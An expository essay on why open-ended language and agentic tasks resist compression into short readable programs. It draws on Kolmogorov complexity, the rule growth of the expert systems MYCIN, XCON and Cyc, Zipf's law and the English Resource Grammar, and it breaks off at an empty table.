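# Why open-ended language, dialogue and agentic tasks resist compression into compact programs

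## What it means to compress a task into a program

In computer science, compressing something means finding a shorter description from which a machine can rebuild the original. The idea is most familiar from files, but it also applies to tasks, since a program is a description of how to do a task. Some tasks have programs that fit on an index card. For others, such as conversing on any subject or carrying out open-ended work on a computer, the only systems that do well are neural networks whose behaviour is encoded in billions or trillions of learned numbers, called parameters. The best known are language models, which learn to predict text. Nobody has written a short program that does the same work, and it is not obvious whether one exists.

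The question matters mainly because people want AI systems whose logic they can inspect. If a bank's software refuses a loan by following written rules, an auditor can find the rule responsible, judge it and change it. The auditor can't do this with a neural network, because it has no written rules. AI systems would be much easier to check if short, readable programs could converse and act as well as neural networks do.

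### Description length

Sorting shows how short a complete description can be. This Python function puts any list of numbers in order:

```python
def sort(items):
    result = []
    for x in items:
        i = 0
        while i < len(result) and result[i] <= x:
            i += 1
        result.insert(i, x)
    return result
```

A sorting function can be written in fewer than 200 characters. Ten different numbers can arrive in 3,628,800 orders, and the function handles all of them because every case depends on the same relation between a smaller number and a larger one. A program that answers whatever a stranger asks would have to handle much less uniform cases. One stranger might ask whether a cat may travel on the night train to Vienna, and the next might ask why her brother went quiet at dinner. A programmer can write a branch for the question about the cat, but it won't help with the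 one about the brother, because the two questions have no evident relation that a few lines of code could exploit.

Kolmogorov complexity measures this kind of difference. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x and then halts. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s. Grünwald explains in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes K(x) by no more than a constant that is the same for every string, though for short strings this constant can dominate. A more serious problem is that no algorithm can find the shortest program for every string. In practice, people use the shortest program they have found, which gives only an upper bound on K(x).

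Most data is a mixture of pattern and accident, and the two-part code is a way of charging for both. The first part describes a program that captures the pattern, and the second lists whatever the program gets wrong:

total length = L(program) + L(data given program)

By this accounting, the best program is the one with the smallest total. Three strings of 10,000 bits can serve as examples. The first is the block 0001 repeated 2,500 times, and the second records 10,000 tosses of a fair coin. Both are Grünwald's. The third is the first string with 50 randomly chosen bits flipped.

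| String | L(program) | L(data given program) | Total, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0001 repeated | 344 | 0 | 344 |
| Coin tosses | about 100 | 10,000 | about 10,100 |
| 0001 repeated, 50 bits flipped | about 650 | 700 | about 1,350 |

Grünwald's one-line loop takes 344 bits because it has 43 characters at eight bits each. For the coin tosses, almost certainly no program is shorter than a print command followed by the whole string. In the third row, each exception takes 14 bits, enough to specify any one of 10,000 positions, and the code that does the flipping adds perhaps 300 bits. The description is still far shorter than the string, but with around 670 exceptions, this simple way of listing positions would save nothing.

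A pattern can also be statistical. Another of Grünwald's strings has about four 0s for every 1, in no particular order. No loop can print it, but a program that predicts "0 with probability 0.8" still makes it compressible, because a code can give likely symbols shorter codewords than unlikely ones. A symbol with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so each 0 takes 0.32 bits and each 1 takes 2.32, or about 7,200 bits for the whole string instead of 10,000. The second term is calculated this way for any program that outputs probabilities, including language models.

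The two-part code can be applied to a task by treating a long record of inputs and acceptable outputs as the data. The sorting function needs no corrections. A short program for answering strangers needs an enormous list of them, and its author can shorten the list only by adding rules, which lengthen the program. A rule shortens the total description if it removes more bits of correction than it takes to write. A rule that covers a thousand cases easily does this, but one that covers a single case just moves bits from the corrections to the program. A task made up largely of such single cases will therefore have a long description, however it is divided between program and corrections.

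For a neural network, the first term is hard to pin down because it depends on how many digits of each parameter are written out. *Does Compression Imply Generalization* (2026) points out that this choice also shifts the balance between the two terms. Counting the stored parameters can also give far too high a figure, especially for a large network trained on little data, according to Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. They describe a method that uses fewer bits by encoding the training run. The sender and receiver start with identical networks. For each piece of data, the sender transmits only the information that the network fails to predict, and both sides then train on that piece, so they finish with the same parameters. The total number of bits sent, minus the bits the finished network would need to encode the same data, gives an estimate of how much information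 the parameters have absorbed, though Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that it is not rigorous. The size of a model's file is therefore an upper limit on the information in it, and the true amount may be much lower.

### Three things people call compression

Engineers often compress a network into a smaller network. They remove parameters, train a small network to imitate a large one, or store each parameter in fewer bits. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, an open-weight language model, stores 2.8 trillion parameters in a four-bit format, where 16 bits has been common. The resulting file is smaller, but it still consists of learned numbers that are no easier to understand than before.

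Researchers also say that a language model compresses text, meaning that it predicts text well. *The KoLMogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares prediction with programming on a sequence of 74 bytes, or 592 bits. The sequence contains some arbitrary numbers, three runs that increase by fixed steps, and a repeat of part of the beginning. The file compressor gzip doesn't shrink it at all. A language model's predictions reduce it to 416 bits. The first number, which is unpredictable, takes 11.8 bits, while the last takes only 0.04 because the repeat is obvious by then. A five-part program in a small purpose-built language takes 320 bits, 181 of which are used to list the arbitrary numbers. The comparison favors the language model because the 416 bits exclude the model itself, which is needed to decode the message. The program also needs an interpreter, but that is much smaller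 than the model.

In the remaining sense, compressing a task means replacing a network with readable code. This sometimes succeeds outright in mathematics. Huang, Jackson and Lee (2026), in *From Black Box to Bijection*, interpreted a trained model to build an explicit algorithm for the zeta map, a one-to-one correspondence from combinatorics. The dispute over conversation and agents is about this kind of compression. The goal is a compact program, meaning source code that is short enough for a person or a small team to read, check and change, and that contains no large learned model.

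Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026) shows why the last condition is needed. It is a single file of 200 lines of plain Python that trains and runs a GPT, the type of network behind ChatGPT, and Karpathy described everything beyond those lines as "just efficiency". According to MarketNews, which summarised the post, the resulting toy model has 4,192 parameters and makes up plausible names. A commercial chatbot is trained in much the same way, but with billions of parameters and trillions of words or word fragments. Whatever lets it answer a question about trains was learned from that text and is stored in the parameters, not in the code.

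AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, is a stranger case because it trained on no human games. From the rules of the game and a simple learning algorithm, it produced megabytes of parameters that play better than any person. By Kolmogorov's measure, those parameters contain almost no information, since a short program could regenerate them. Finzi and colleagues consider this a defect of the measure, which sets no limit on running time, because regenerating AlphaZero takes thousands of hours on specialised chips. The measure is also inadequate for anyone who wants to inspect the system, since one can read the rules of chess and the whole learning algorithm without learning why the trained system gave up its bishop. A low K(x) therefore does not guarantee a compact program that is practical to run or that explains the system's behaviour.

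### Large is one thing, unreadable another

A big city's telephone directory is large and has no compact description, because the numbers follow no useful rule. But anyone can read it, each line means what it appears to mean, and a clerk can correct one entry without changing the others.

Conversely, a task can have a short program even when a network that performs it is hard to interpret. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks meant as test cases for interpretation. One of them, with 432 parameters, takes in ten numbers and reports the position of the second largest, correctly 95.3% of the time. A programmer could do the job without error in a few lines. The researchers worked out that several of the network's 16 internal units keep track of running maxima, and they built a larger network by hand on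 that principle, which reached 99%. But they could not match most of the original's units to anything in their own design. Their demanding standard for understanding a network is to derive its accuracy from its parameters at least as precisely as one could by running it on random examples with the same amount of computation. The largest network they believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, a talk from the end of August, Hilton (2026) still described networks of this size as "remarkably challenging to fully interpret".

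Ordinary software lies between the extremes. The blogger sk ran four counting tools over the core of the Linux operating system and got about 43.2 million lines (*Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*). At the large end, the Kimi K3 download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The other sizes below are estimates, assuming 40 characters per line of code and four bytes per parameter in ARC's network.

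| | Approximate size | Can people read it? |
|---|---|---|
| ARC's 432-parameter network | 1.7 kilobytes | Only in part, so far |
| Karpathy's script | 8 kilobytes | Yes, all of it |
| Linux kernel 7.2 | 1.7 gigabytes | Yes, a piece at a time |
| Kimi K3 | 1.56 terabytes | No |

At one line per second, Karpathy's script takes under four minutes to read, and the Linux kernel takes 500 days without a break. The kernel is therefore not a compact program, but the people who maintain one of its drivers can read, check and change that driver. Kimi K3 is about 900 times larger than the kernel and, more importantly, its parameters are not divided into parts with stated purposes. Even a proof that conversation needs a gigabyte of description would not settle whether that gigabyte has to be undivided like Kimi K3's parameters, or could be organized into parts with stated purposes, like Linux, or into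 separate entries, like a telephone directory.

### A strong claim and a weak one

The strong form of the claim that open-ended tasks resist compression is that no compact program can match neural networks at open conversation, general language understanding or open-ended work as an agent. One working example would refute this claim, but proving it is harder because a proof has to rule out every compact program, including those nobody has thought of.

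Chaitin showed in 1974 that for any formal system of proof there is a constant L such that the system cannot prove that any specific string has Kolmogorov complexity above L, even though nearly all long strings do. Finzi and colleagues note that L is often no more than a few thousand, which is tiny compared with the terabytes in a frontier model. So nobody is going to prove that no ten-kilobyte program prints a particular transcript of human conversation. A transcript that looks irregular could still have a short program that prints it. Cryptographers, for example, rely on generators that stretch a short key into a long string that, as far as anyone knows, no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses, even though a short program produces it.

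Chaitin's theorem is about programs that reproduce a single string exactly and have unlimited time to do it. A conversational program must reply within seconds to people it has never met, and theorems about prediction come closer to that situation. Still, saying that conversation is obviously too complicated doesn't prove the strong claim.

The weak claim is that nobody has yet found a compact program for these tasks, and that the parts that resist compression can be named. They are rules that interact, as the builders of expert systems discovered when their collections of if-then rules grew; the rare expressions that together make up much of language; the number of facts; and the situations that no designer listed in advance. This claim covers only the attempts made so far. Human programmers made most of them, and models that write code joined the search only recently. The claim can also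 be false for part of a task. If plain code can run nine steps of a job and only the tenth needs a language model, then those nine steps have a compact program and only the tenth resists compression.

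## How expert systems broke down as their rules multiplied

From the 1970s on, AI researchers tried to write down specialists' judgment as readable rules in programs called expert systems. Such a program keeps the facts of the current case in a working memory and its knowledge of the subject in a list of if-then rules. A component called the inference engine looks for a rule whose conditions match the facts, applies it, updates the facts and repeats the process. The engine can be short, and the same one can be used for any subject. Knowledge specific to a subject, such as medicine or computer hardware, goes mostly into the rules, so the number of rules roughly indicates how long a program the subject needs.

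Suppose the job is to check orders for computers. In the rules below, a backplane is the board that circuit modules plug into.

```
1. IF   the order has a disk drive but no disk controller
   THEN add a disk controller

2. IF   a controller has no free slot in any backplane
   THEN add a backplane

3. IF   a backplane has no room in any cabinet
   THEN add a cabinet
```

A customer orders a disk drive for a machine whose backplanes and cabinets are all full. Only rule 1 matches at first, and it adds a controller. No slot is free for the controller, so rule 2 adds a backplane. No cabinet has room for the backplane, so rule 3 adds a cabinet. The three rules together connect disk drives with cabinets, though no single rule does. If the customer asks why the bill includes a cabinet, the program can print the rules that added it.

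### MYCIN

Stanford researchers built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics. Its several hundred rules covered blood infections and later meningitis. Its engine started with a question, such as which organism was causing the infection, and searched for rules that could answer it, which is the opposite direction from the example above.

In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) tested MYCIN on ten difficult cases of meningitis. They gave the same written summaries to MYCIN and to eight people at Stanford, including a medical student and five faculty specialists in infectious disease. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated every prescription and the treatment each patient had received. The raters did not know that one of the prescribers was a program.

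| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 | 65% |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 | 62.5% |
| Treatment actually given | 46 | 57.5% |
| Average of the five faculty specialists | 44.4 | 55.5% |
| Resident | 36 | 45% |
| Student | 24 | 30% |

With only ten cases, MYCIN's lead of two ratings over the best specialist means little, but it clearly performed at the specialists' level. Its prescriptions also covered every treatable organism, while five of the eight people at Stanford missed at least one, mostly in a case of tuberculous meningitis. Yu and colleagues attributed the result partly to the detail of MYCIN's meningitis rules, which were more comprehensive than most physicians' knowledge. A rare disease also stays in the program once somebody has entered it, whereas a physician may forget it.

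The test also made MYCIN's task easier, because a person had already summarized the hospital record and every patient had infectious meningitis. The study therefore could not show what MYCIN would do with a patient whose headache had some unrelated cause. Yu and colleagues left open whether doctors would accept the program. A National Academies report later described MYCIN as a classic that was not in active use.

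### XCON at Digital Equipment

The Digital Equipment Corporation let customers choose from hundreds of components for its VAX computers, and most of the systems were one of a kind. Before the factory could build one, somebody had to check whether the parts would work together, add what was missing and decide where everything went. Digital had tried several times to automate this with conventional programs and failed. John McDermott, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed an expert system instead. He called it R1, and Digital later renamed it XCON.

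McDermott's *The Formative Years* (1981) is a frank history of a program for configuring VAX computers. A typical VAX had about 90 components, and configuring one took around a thousand steps. The first prototype, in April 1979, had about 250 rules and could handle simple orders. McDermott guessed that it contained half the knowledge it needed. Five months later it had 750 rules. The roughly 500 new rules, which handled special situations, were twice as many as the basic task had required.

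That autumn, six experts checked the program's output for 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Digital put the program into regular use in January 1980 and expected it to configure at least 90% of orders correctly before long. But between May and December, the factories reported problems with about 40% of orders. The causes were split fairly evenly among wrong rules, missing rules, wrong component data, errors in entering the order, and false alarms, so wrong or missing rules affected about 16% of orders. In retrospect, McDermott was not surprised, because the program had processed only a tiny fraction of the orders that customers could place.

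Meanwhile, McDermott and three colleagues rewrote the whole program. The new version did slightly more with about 500 rules instead of 750. Some of the saving came from a better programming language and from dropping unnecessary tests, but about 150 rules were removed because they were redundant or because a more general rule could replace several of them. This was compression in the sense of the two-part code, but by December the count had risen to 850. About 100 of the additional rules filled gaps that the problem reports had exposed, and the other 250 gave the program new abilities, such as planning where the cabinets would stand in a customer's room.

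The growth continued after Digital took over. KubeDojo's unsigned history *The Rule-Based Fortune* gives figures for 1982 and 1983, taken from a retrospective by the XCON team. The last figure in the table comes from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987).

| Date | Rules | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 | McDermott |
| September 1979 | about 750 | McDermott |
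| June 1980, after the rewrite | about 500 | McDermott |
| December 1980 | about 850 | McDermott |
| 1982 | about 2,000 | KubeDojo |
| November 1983 | about 3,300 | KubeDojo |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Soloway and colleagues |

According to Soloway and colleagues, about half of the 6,200 rules changed every year, or about a dozen every working day. Wright (1993) cites a similar estimate from Digital, that 40 to 50% of the system's product knowledge changed annually. Much of this change came from Digital's changing hardware line rather than from mistakes in the rules. For example, a rule about a cabinet became useless once the company stopped selling that cabinet.

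Digital planned a group of 12 people to look after XCON in its first year, and its programmers needed about three months to become proficient in the rule language. In *R1 And Beyond* (1984), an account from inside the company, Polit judged that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. Digital eventually trained its maintainers with a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Course notes from the University of Auckland put the cost of XCON at "many millions of dollars", without a breakdown.

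Even so, XCON paid for itself. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reported savings of $25 million a year, and the Auckland notes repeat a claim by Digital of about $40 million. By 1986 the program had processed 80,000 orders with an accuracy of 95 to 98%, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. Soloway and colleagues also called its performance satisfactory, but they complained that it was increasingly hard to change, and Digital had started rewriting it in a new language, RIME, for that reason. XCON is therefore much better evidence that a narrow task can require many rules, which become hard for people to maintain, than that rules give bad answers.

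### What experts could not state

An expert at configuring computers can usually see at a glance that a layout is wrong, but may not be able to list in advance everything that could be wrong. Builders of expert systems called this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. McDermott got around it by showing experts the program's output and waiting for objections. Each objection led to a conversation that usually produced several rules, including some not directly related to the original mistake. He came to believe that this was the only way to extract the knowledge.

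The experts also could not reliably tell when they had explained everything. They swore they had done so for two parts of the task, so McDermott wrote those parts as ordinary fixed procedures. They were mistaken, and in the rewrite he had to replace the procedures with about 25 rules.

One of the main reasons for building XCON had been to add missing components to incomplete orders, which made up about a fifth of the total. In July 1980, a factory manager complained that this made the program less useful. When an order was incomplete, the factory built what it could and asked the customer about the rest, so a diagram that included parts nobody had ordered didn't help. The factory staff already knew this, but the subject had never come up. Fixing the problem took another 50 rules.

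Schoen, Smith and Buchanan (1988) regarded knowledge acquisition as the central problem of expert systems. They thought it lasts as long as the system does, because the subject changes and users ask for more. XCON's history fits this description.

Missing knowledge also explains why expert systems were brittle, meaning that they worked well inside their subject and failed abruptly just outside it. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) explain in *Expert Systems* that these programs usually relied on what experts had articulated and on ready-made tactics. They seldom reasoned from first principles, because programs that did were too slow for large practical problems. Such a program therefore had nothing to fall back on when its rules didn't cover a case. It might find no matching rule and give no answer, or apply rules that still matched and give a nonsensical one. Early versions of XCON, for instance,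 laid out every computer in a straight line, as if the customer's room were infinitely long. They got some cable lengths wrong, and the rules could not flag the problem because none of them mentioned walls.

### Rules that interfere with one another

Adding the missing rules creates a further difficulty, which the small example at the start of this section can illustrate. Suppose that some customers want to reuse cabinets they already own, and a programmer adds a rule for them:

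```
4. IF   the customer is reusing cabinets
        and the order contains an added cabinet
   THEN remove the added cabinet
```

When such a customer orders the disk drive, rule 3 adds a cabinet and rule 4 removes it. The backplane then has no room again, so rule 3 adds another, and the program never finishes. A reader who checked either rule alone would find nothing wrong.

Real inference engines have ways of choosing between rules that match at the same time, but these have side effects. In OPS, the language in which McDermott wrote XCON, one rule takes precedence over another if it matches everything the other matches and something more. A programmer who adds a narrow rule can therefore change when a broader one applies without editing the broader one. *A trade-off between domain knowledge and problem-solving method* describes this as the general experience with such tools. Programmers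 could add rules very easily, but the new rules "invariably affected the prior performance of the system". McDermott reported that XCON had acquired large new abilities with almost no change to its existing rules, but he was writing when it had 850 rules, whereas Soloway and colleagues were writing when it had 6,200.

Among n rules there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of possible conflicts grows much faster than the number of rules. XCON's 250 original rules formed 31,125 pairs. Its 6,200 rules formed 19,216,900, about 617 times as many, although the rule base was only 25 times as large. For 10,000 rules the number is

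10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000

At one second per pair, checking them all would take 19 months without a break.

This overstates the work, because most pairs of rules are unrelated. *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) describes an automatic checker for ONCOCIN, an expert system that advised doctors on cancer treatment. The checker sorts the rules into sets that determine the same quantity in the same context, such as the dose of one drug in one course of chemotherapy, and checks each set separately. If 10,000 rules divided evenly into 1,000 sets of ten, only 45,000 pairs would remain, which would take twelve and a half hours to check at the same pace. Good organization can remove most of the quadratic growth, but checking each set separately will miss problems caused by chains of rules in other sets.

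Missing rules are harder to deal with. The ONCOCIN checker lists every combination of conditions and looks for a rule to cover each. In one example, a dose depended on three conditions with two values each, which gave eight combinations. The checker found two rules that duplicated each other, two that contradicted each other, and two combinations with no rule. Eight combinations are easy to inspect, but every additional yes-or-no condition doubles the number, and twenty such conditions produce 1,048,576. Many of these will be impossible, such as Suwa and colleagues' example of a pregnant man, but ruling them out takes more knowledge of the subject. The method also assumes that somebody can list the relevant conditions, and a conversation with a stranger doesn't specify them as a cancer protocol does.

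Large rule bases can also be hard to understand even when each rule is readable. Anybody with some training could read one XCON rule, but McDermott found that a knowledge base built up piece by piece becomes "convoluted". *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* traces a related problem to what rules leave out. A medical rule may link a finding to a disease without recording the model of the disease that justifies the link, or the strategy behind the order of the program's questions. A maintainer can read such a rule without knowing whether it is safe to change. Writing those reasons down makes the system easier to understand and modify, but also makes the description longer.

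### Cyc and the attempt to write down common sense

Expert systems may have been brittle because they had too few rules, and a program with enough general knowledge might have had something to fall back on. Douglas Lenat spent nearly forty years testing this idea through Cyc, a project he began with Mary Shepherd in 1984. *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (Wolfram, 2023) describes the plan as stating knowledge about the world in logic and having a computer combine the statements to draw conclusions.

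Lenat (1995) explains in *CYC* why his team chose to write the system's knowledge by hand. A program that reads "The box is in the pen" has to know how big boxes and pens are before it can tell which kind of pen the writer means. So a program needs common sense to read, but reading is its only quick way to acquire common sense. Lenat planned to enter about a million statements by hand, enough that from the mid-1990s the system would gather most of its further knowledge by reading and learning. He wrote that the team had started out "knowing we had little chance of success".

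By 1995 the Cyc team had put in a person-century of work and entered roughly a million statements, such as that you have to be awake to eat. They also found ways to keep the number down. Cyc contained about a thousand occupations, and a separate rule for each unrelated pair, such as surgeons and masons or doctors and plumbers, would have required about a million rules. Instead, the team used one general rule, that two occupations are probably unrelated unless one is a kind of the other, and about a thousand specific rules such as "Surgeons are doctors". Common sense evidently contains regularities that make its description much shorter.

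Other problems grew with the rule base. The Cyc team originally gave each statement a numerical degree of certainty. Lenat abandoned this because contributors would adjust the fourth or fifth decimal place to make one rule override another, and with dozens of people inventing numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules, nobody could keep track. Statements were also true only in certain circumstances. For example, you can usually see a person's nose but not their heart, but you can't see the nose in the dark, and you can see the heart during heart surgery. The team therefore divided Cyc into contexts, each with its own assumptions, and by 1995 was writing hundreds of specialized ones for situations such as weddings, camping trips and supermarket shopping. This kept contradictory rules apart, but the team had to think of the situations. Cyc also might be unable to use a fact it had stored, because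 Lenat stopped requiring the engine to find every valid conclusion in order to make it faster and its language more expressive.

Yuxi Liu's archival essay on Cyc, which Tsai quoted in *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), begins by saying that the project failed. Liu estimates that Cyc grew to some 30 million assertions and took 2,000 person-years and $200 million to build. Printed one assertion to a line, it would be somewhat shorter than the Linux kernel, so like the kernel, it could be read piece by piece but was far from compact.

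Comparing Lenat's figures with Liu's gives a rough test of the original plan. By Lenat's figures, the team had averaged 10,000 statements per person-year by 1995. By Liu's, the average over the whole project was 15,000. If reading had taken over from manual entry, the rate should have risen by orders of magnitude, but it rose by half. The two counts may not cover the same things, and Lenat himself considered the exact number of assertions unimportant. Still, the comparison agrees with Liu's finding that the breakthrough Lenat repeatedly predicted never came.

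Cyc did find customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic in which doctors could type "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" and were to receive a list of study candidates with the reasoning behind each choice. The developers had to add medical knowledge to Cyc, as they would have for any expert system. Liu argues that all of Cyc's known commercial uses relied on standard methods like this, and found no evidence that its store of common sense gave it an advantage over competitors.

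Cyc is weaker evidence than its size suggests about whether a large enough knowledge base stops being brittle. Its developers never ran it on public benchmarks, so nobody outside the company can plot how its coverage changed between one million assertions and thirty million. The project shows that one well-funded team could not build a common-sense knowledge base that extended itself, but how far short it fell is unknown.

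### Where explicit rules still work

Lenat never accepted that learned models had made Cyc obsolete. In a 2023 paper with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, published the year Lenat died, he argued for combining the two, which Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* summarizes as building a commonsense engine like Cyc into large language models. As with a bank's written loan rules, an auditor can find and correct a statement in Cyc. The statements also had practical uses. One prototype could search a personnel table for employees whose hiring dates came before their births. These advantages don't depend on Cyc having achieved general intelligence.

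Rule-based systems matter most where somebody has already written the rules, most obviously in law. A legislature decides who qualifies for a benefit, publishes the conditions and defines many of the terms, so the programmer does not have to get them from an expert. Oracle's release notes for its software that automates such decisions describe a sample project that screens people for social services. When the legislation changed, the developers updated the rules and added new screens and test cases. XCON's maintainers also had to keep updating rules, but without a published text to work from. But even in the 1980s, few expert systems succeeded in daily use. Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal (1987), in *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support*, describe their program, which turned astronomers' observing proposals into scheduling parameters, as one of very few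 rule-based expert systems ever to become operational.

Much of this evidence reflects how quickly people could write and update rules, rather than whether rules can capture open-ended tasks. XCON's maintainers had to change a dozen rules a day because the products changed, and even the shortest possible program for the task would have needed updating. Cyc's contributors each entered a few dozen statements a day. A faster and cheaper author, perhaps a language model, would have eased both problems.

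Making rules easier to write would help less with the other difficulties. Each new rule can interact with existing ones, so checking rules would have to become easier too. Entering rules faster also wouldn't reduce the amount of knowledge the task required. XCON configured one manufacturer's computers, a task with known parts and definite right answers, yet it needed thousands of rules even after an expert rewrite had cut an early version by a third. Open conversation would probably need at least as many.

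XCON's maintainers also had a prompt source of error reports, which Cyc's lacked. Technicians built real machines from XCON's diagrams, and the factory staff who supervised the program filled in a form whenever they believed it had configured a system wrongly. Each form concerned a particular order, which gave the maintainers a place to start looking for the cause. Errors in common-sense rules don't show up so promptly, so whoever writes those rules, whether a person or a model, needs another way to find out which ones are missing.

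## Why the long tail of language defeats lists of rules

A rule writer can find missing rules by ranking everything in a large sample of text by how often it occurs and working down from the top, so that each new rule handles the most common case not yet covered. Richard Wallace relied on this idea when he wrote the chatbot A.L.I.C.E. as a long list of patterns. How much text a given number of rules can cover depends on how steeply the frequencies fall.

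### Zipf's law and Heaps' law

According to Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank. The second most common word in English appears about half as often as the most common, "the", and the 10,000th about one ten-thousandth as often. Someone who writes rules for words in order of frequency therefore makes fast progress at first, then slows down steadily. The words far down the list, known as the long tail, are each very rare, but there are so many that together they make up a good part of any text.

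Heaps' law describes how the vocabulary grows as a text gets longer. A text of n words contains about

V(n) = K × n^β

different words, where for English K is usually between 10 and 100 and β between 0.4 and 0.6. With K = 50 and β = 0.5, a million words of text contain 50,000 different words, and 100 million contain 500,000. A rule writer who had dealt with every word in the smaller sample would know only a tenth of the vocabulary of the larger one. New words do become less frequent, from about one word in 40 at the end of the first million to one in 400 at the end of the hundredth, but the formula has no ceiling. Many of the newcomers are names, numbers and misspellings, which one general fallback can treat alike. The others need an entry each.

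### What ten times as many rules buys

Suppose that a language has a million items, where an item is anything that needs its own rule, and that their frequencies follow Zipf's law exactly. The share of uses that the top k rules cover is then

coverage(k) = (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000)

The sum up to k is close to ln k + 0.577, so the denominator is about 14.39.

| Rules | Sum up to k | Uses covered | Sentences covered, at five items each |
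|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.49 | 52% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 9.79 | 68% | 15% |
| 100,000 | 12.09 | 84% | 42% |
| 1,000,000 | 14.39 | 100% | 100% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of rules adds ln 10, or 2.30, to the sum and raises coverage by 16 percentage points. The first thousand rules cover half of all uses, while the last 900,000 cover 16%. A list of 6,200 rules, as long as XCON's, would cover 65%.

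Counting bits with the two-part code leads to the same conclusion. The 100,000th most common item accounts for one use in 1.4 million. If its rule takes 400 bits to write and saves 10 bits of correction each time it applies, it has to apply 40 times to save as many bits as it took to write, which takes about 58 million uses across all items.

Rules cover a smaller share of sentences than of single items, because a sentence is covered only if every item in it is. The last column of the table shows sentence coverage, assuming that a sentence needs five items and that each is covered or not independently of the others. Covering 84% of items therefore covers 0.84⁵, or about 42%, of sentences. Covering 90% of such sentences would take about 741,000 rules.

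Words in real text do not occur independently. Someone who writes about church organs will use "windchest", "pallet" and "tracker" close together, so the gaps cluster in a few sentences and more than 42% of sentences have none. But for an organ builder, the program still fails on nearly every sentence. The calculation also assumes that a program can handle a sentence once it can handle each item, which overestimates coverage if the meaning depends on how the items combine.

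The result also depends on how quickly frequency falls with rank. If it falls slightly faster, as 1/rank^1.1, the three partial lists cover 69%, 82% and 92% of uses, and the longest covers about 66% of five-item sentences. More importantly, the calculation counts one rule per item, but a single rule can cover many items. A rule for forming plurals covers thousands of nouns, and one general statement about occupations in Cyc replaced about a million specific ones. The million items in the example are those that remain after such generalizations, and how many remain for English is an empirical question.

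### Common words in rare combinations

Dictionaries provide long word lists, but much of the tail consists of ordinary words in combinations or roles that a word list doesn't explain. The linguist Ray Jackendoff estimates that an average adult understands 25,000 idioms, a figure Mollica and Piantadosi use in their count of the vocabulary in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (2019). Even "if" has uses that a rule writer could easily forget, as in "The happy if confused customer left", an example from *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues, 2025).

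Phrases can also attach to one another in several ways. "Put the block in the box on the table" may mean that the block is in the box and should go on the table, or that the box is on the table and the block should go into it. Church and Patil (1982), in *Coping with Syntactic Ambiguity*, counted the possibilities. Adding "in the kitchen" brings the two readings to five, and a fourth phrase brings them to fourteen. The numbers follow a well-known series, the Catalan numbers:

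Cat(n) = C(2n, n) − C(2n, n − 1)

Here n is the number of phrases and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The parser Church and Patil used found the predicted number of structures for sentences with up to nine such phrases. A sentence with nine has 4,862 structures. A person in the room sees where the block is and doesn't notice the other readings.

Pronouns raise a similar problem. In 2011 Hector Levesque, a computer scientist, proposed a test called the Winograd Schema Challenge, made of twin sentences in which a small change alters what a pronoun refers to. One well-known pair is:

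- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too small.

In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" means the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small", "it" means the suitcase, though grammar allows either noun in both sentences. A programmer could write a rule for this: if X doesn't fit in Y, whatever is too big is X, and whatever is too small is Y. The rule works equally well for pianos and vans, but it doesn't cover sentences that end "because it is full of shoes" or "because it won't bend". The first ending requires knowing that a full suitcase has no room, and the second that a flexible object can be folded to fit. Each fact takes a line to write down, but there are a great many such facts, and most are rarely needed.

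No system beat chance on the test until 2018, when one scored 57.1% on 285 examples, according to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023). A year later, a fine-tuned language model scored 90.1%, about as well as people do. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that several such models passed 90% by 2019. A program can exploit weaknesses in the test without understanding the sentences, so the scores may overstate how well those early models understood language. Still, the models reached those scores by training on text, without anyone listing the facts about suitcases.

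### Thirty years of the English Resource Grammar

Grammar is the part of language where linguists have worked hardest to replace lists with general rules. The largest result is the English Resource Grammar (ERG), which a group at Stanford began in 1994 for a speech translation system. Its main author, Dan Flickinger, was still extending it three decades later, as he described in his talk *Implementing a theory at scale* (Flickinger, 2024).

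The ERG consists of a lexicon and a set of rules. The lexicon assigns each word one or more types, which specify what the word can combine with, and the rules build phrases out of words and smaller phrases. A separate program, the parser, takes a sentence and returns every structure the grammar permits. The grammar is meant to be strict as well as broad, so it should accept "much more important" and reject "very more important".

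| Version | Syntactic rules | Word types | Lexicon entries | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
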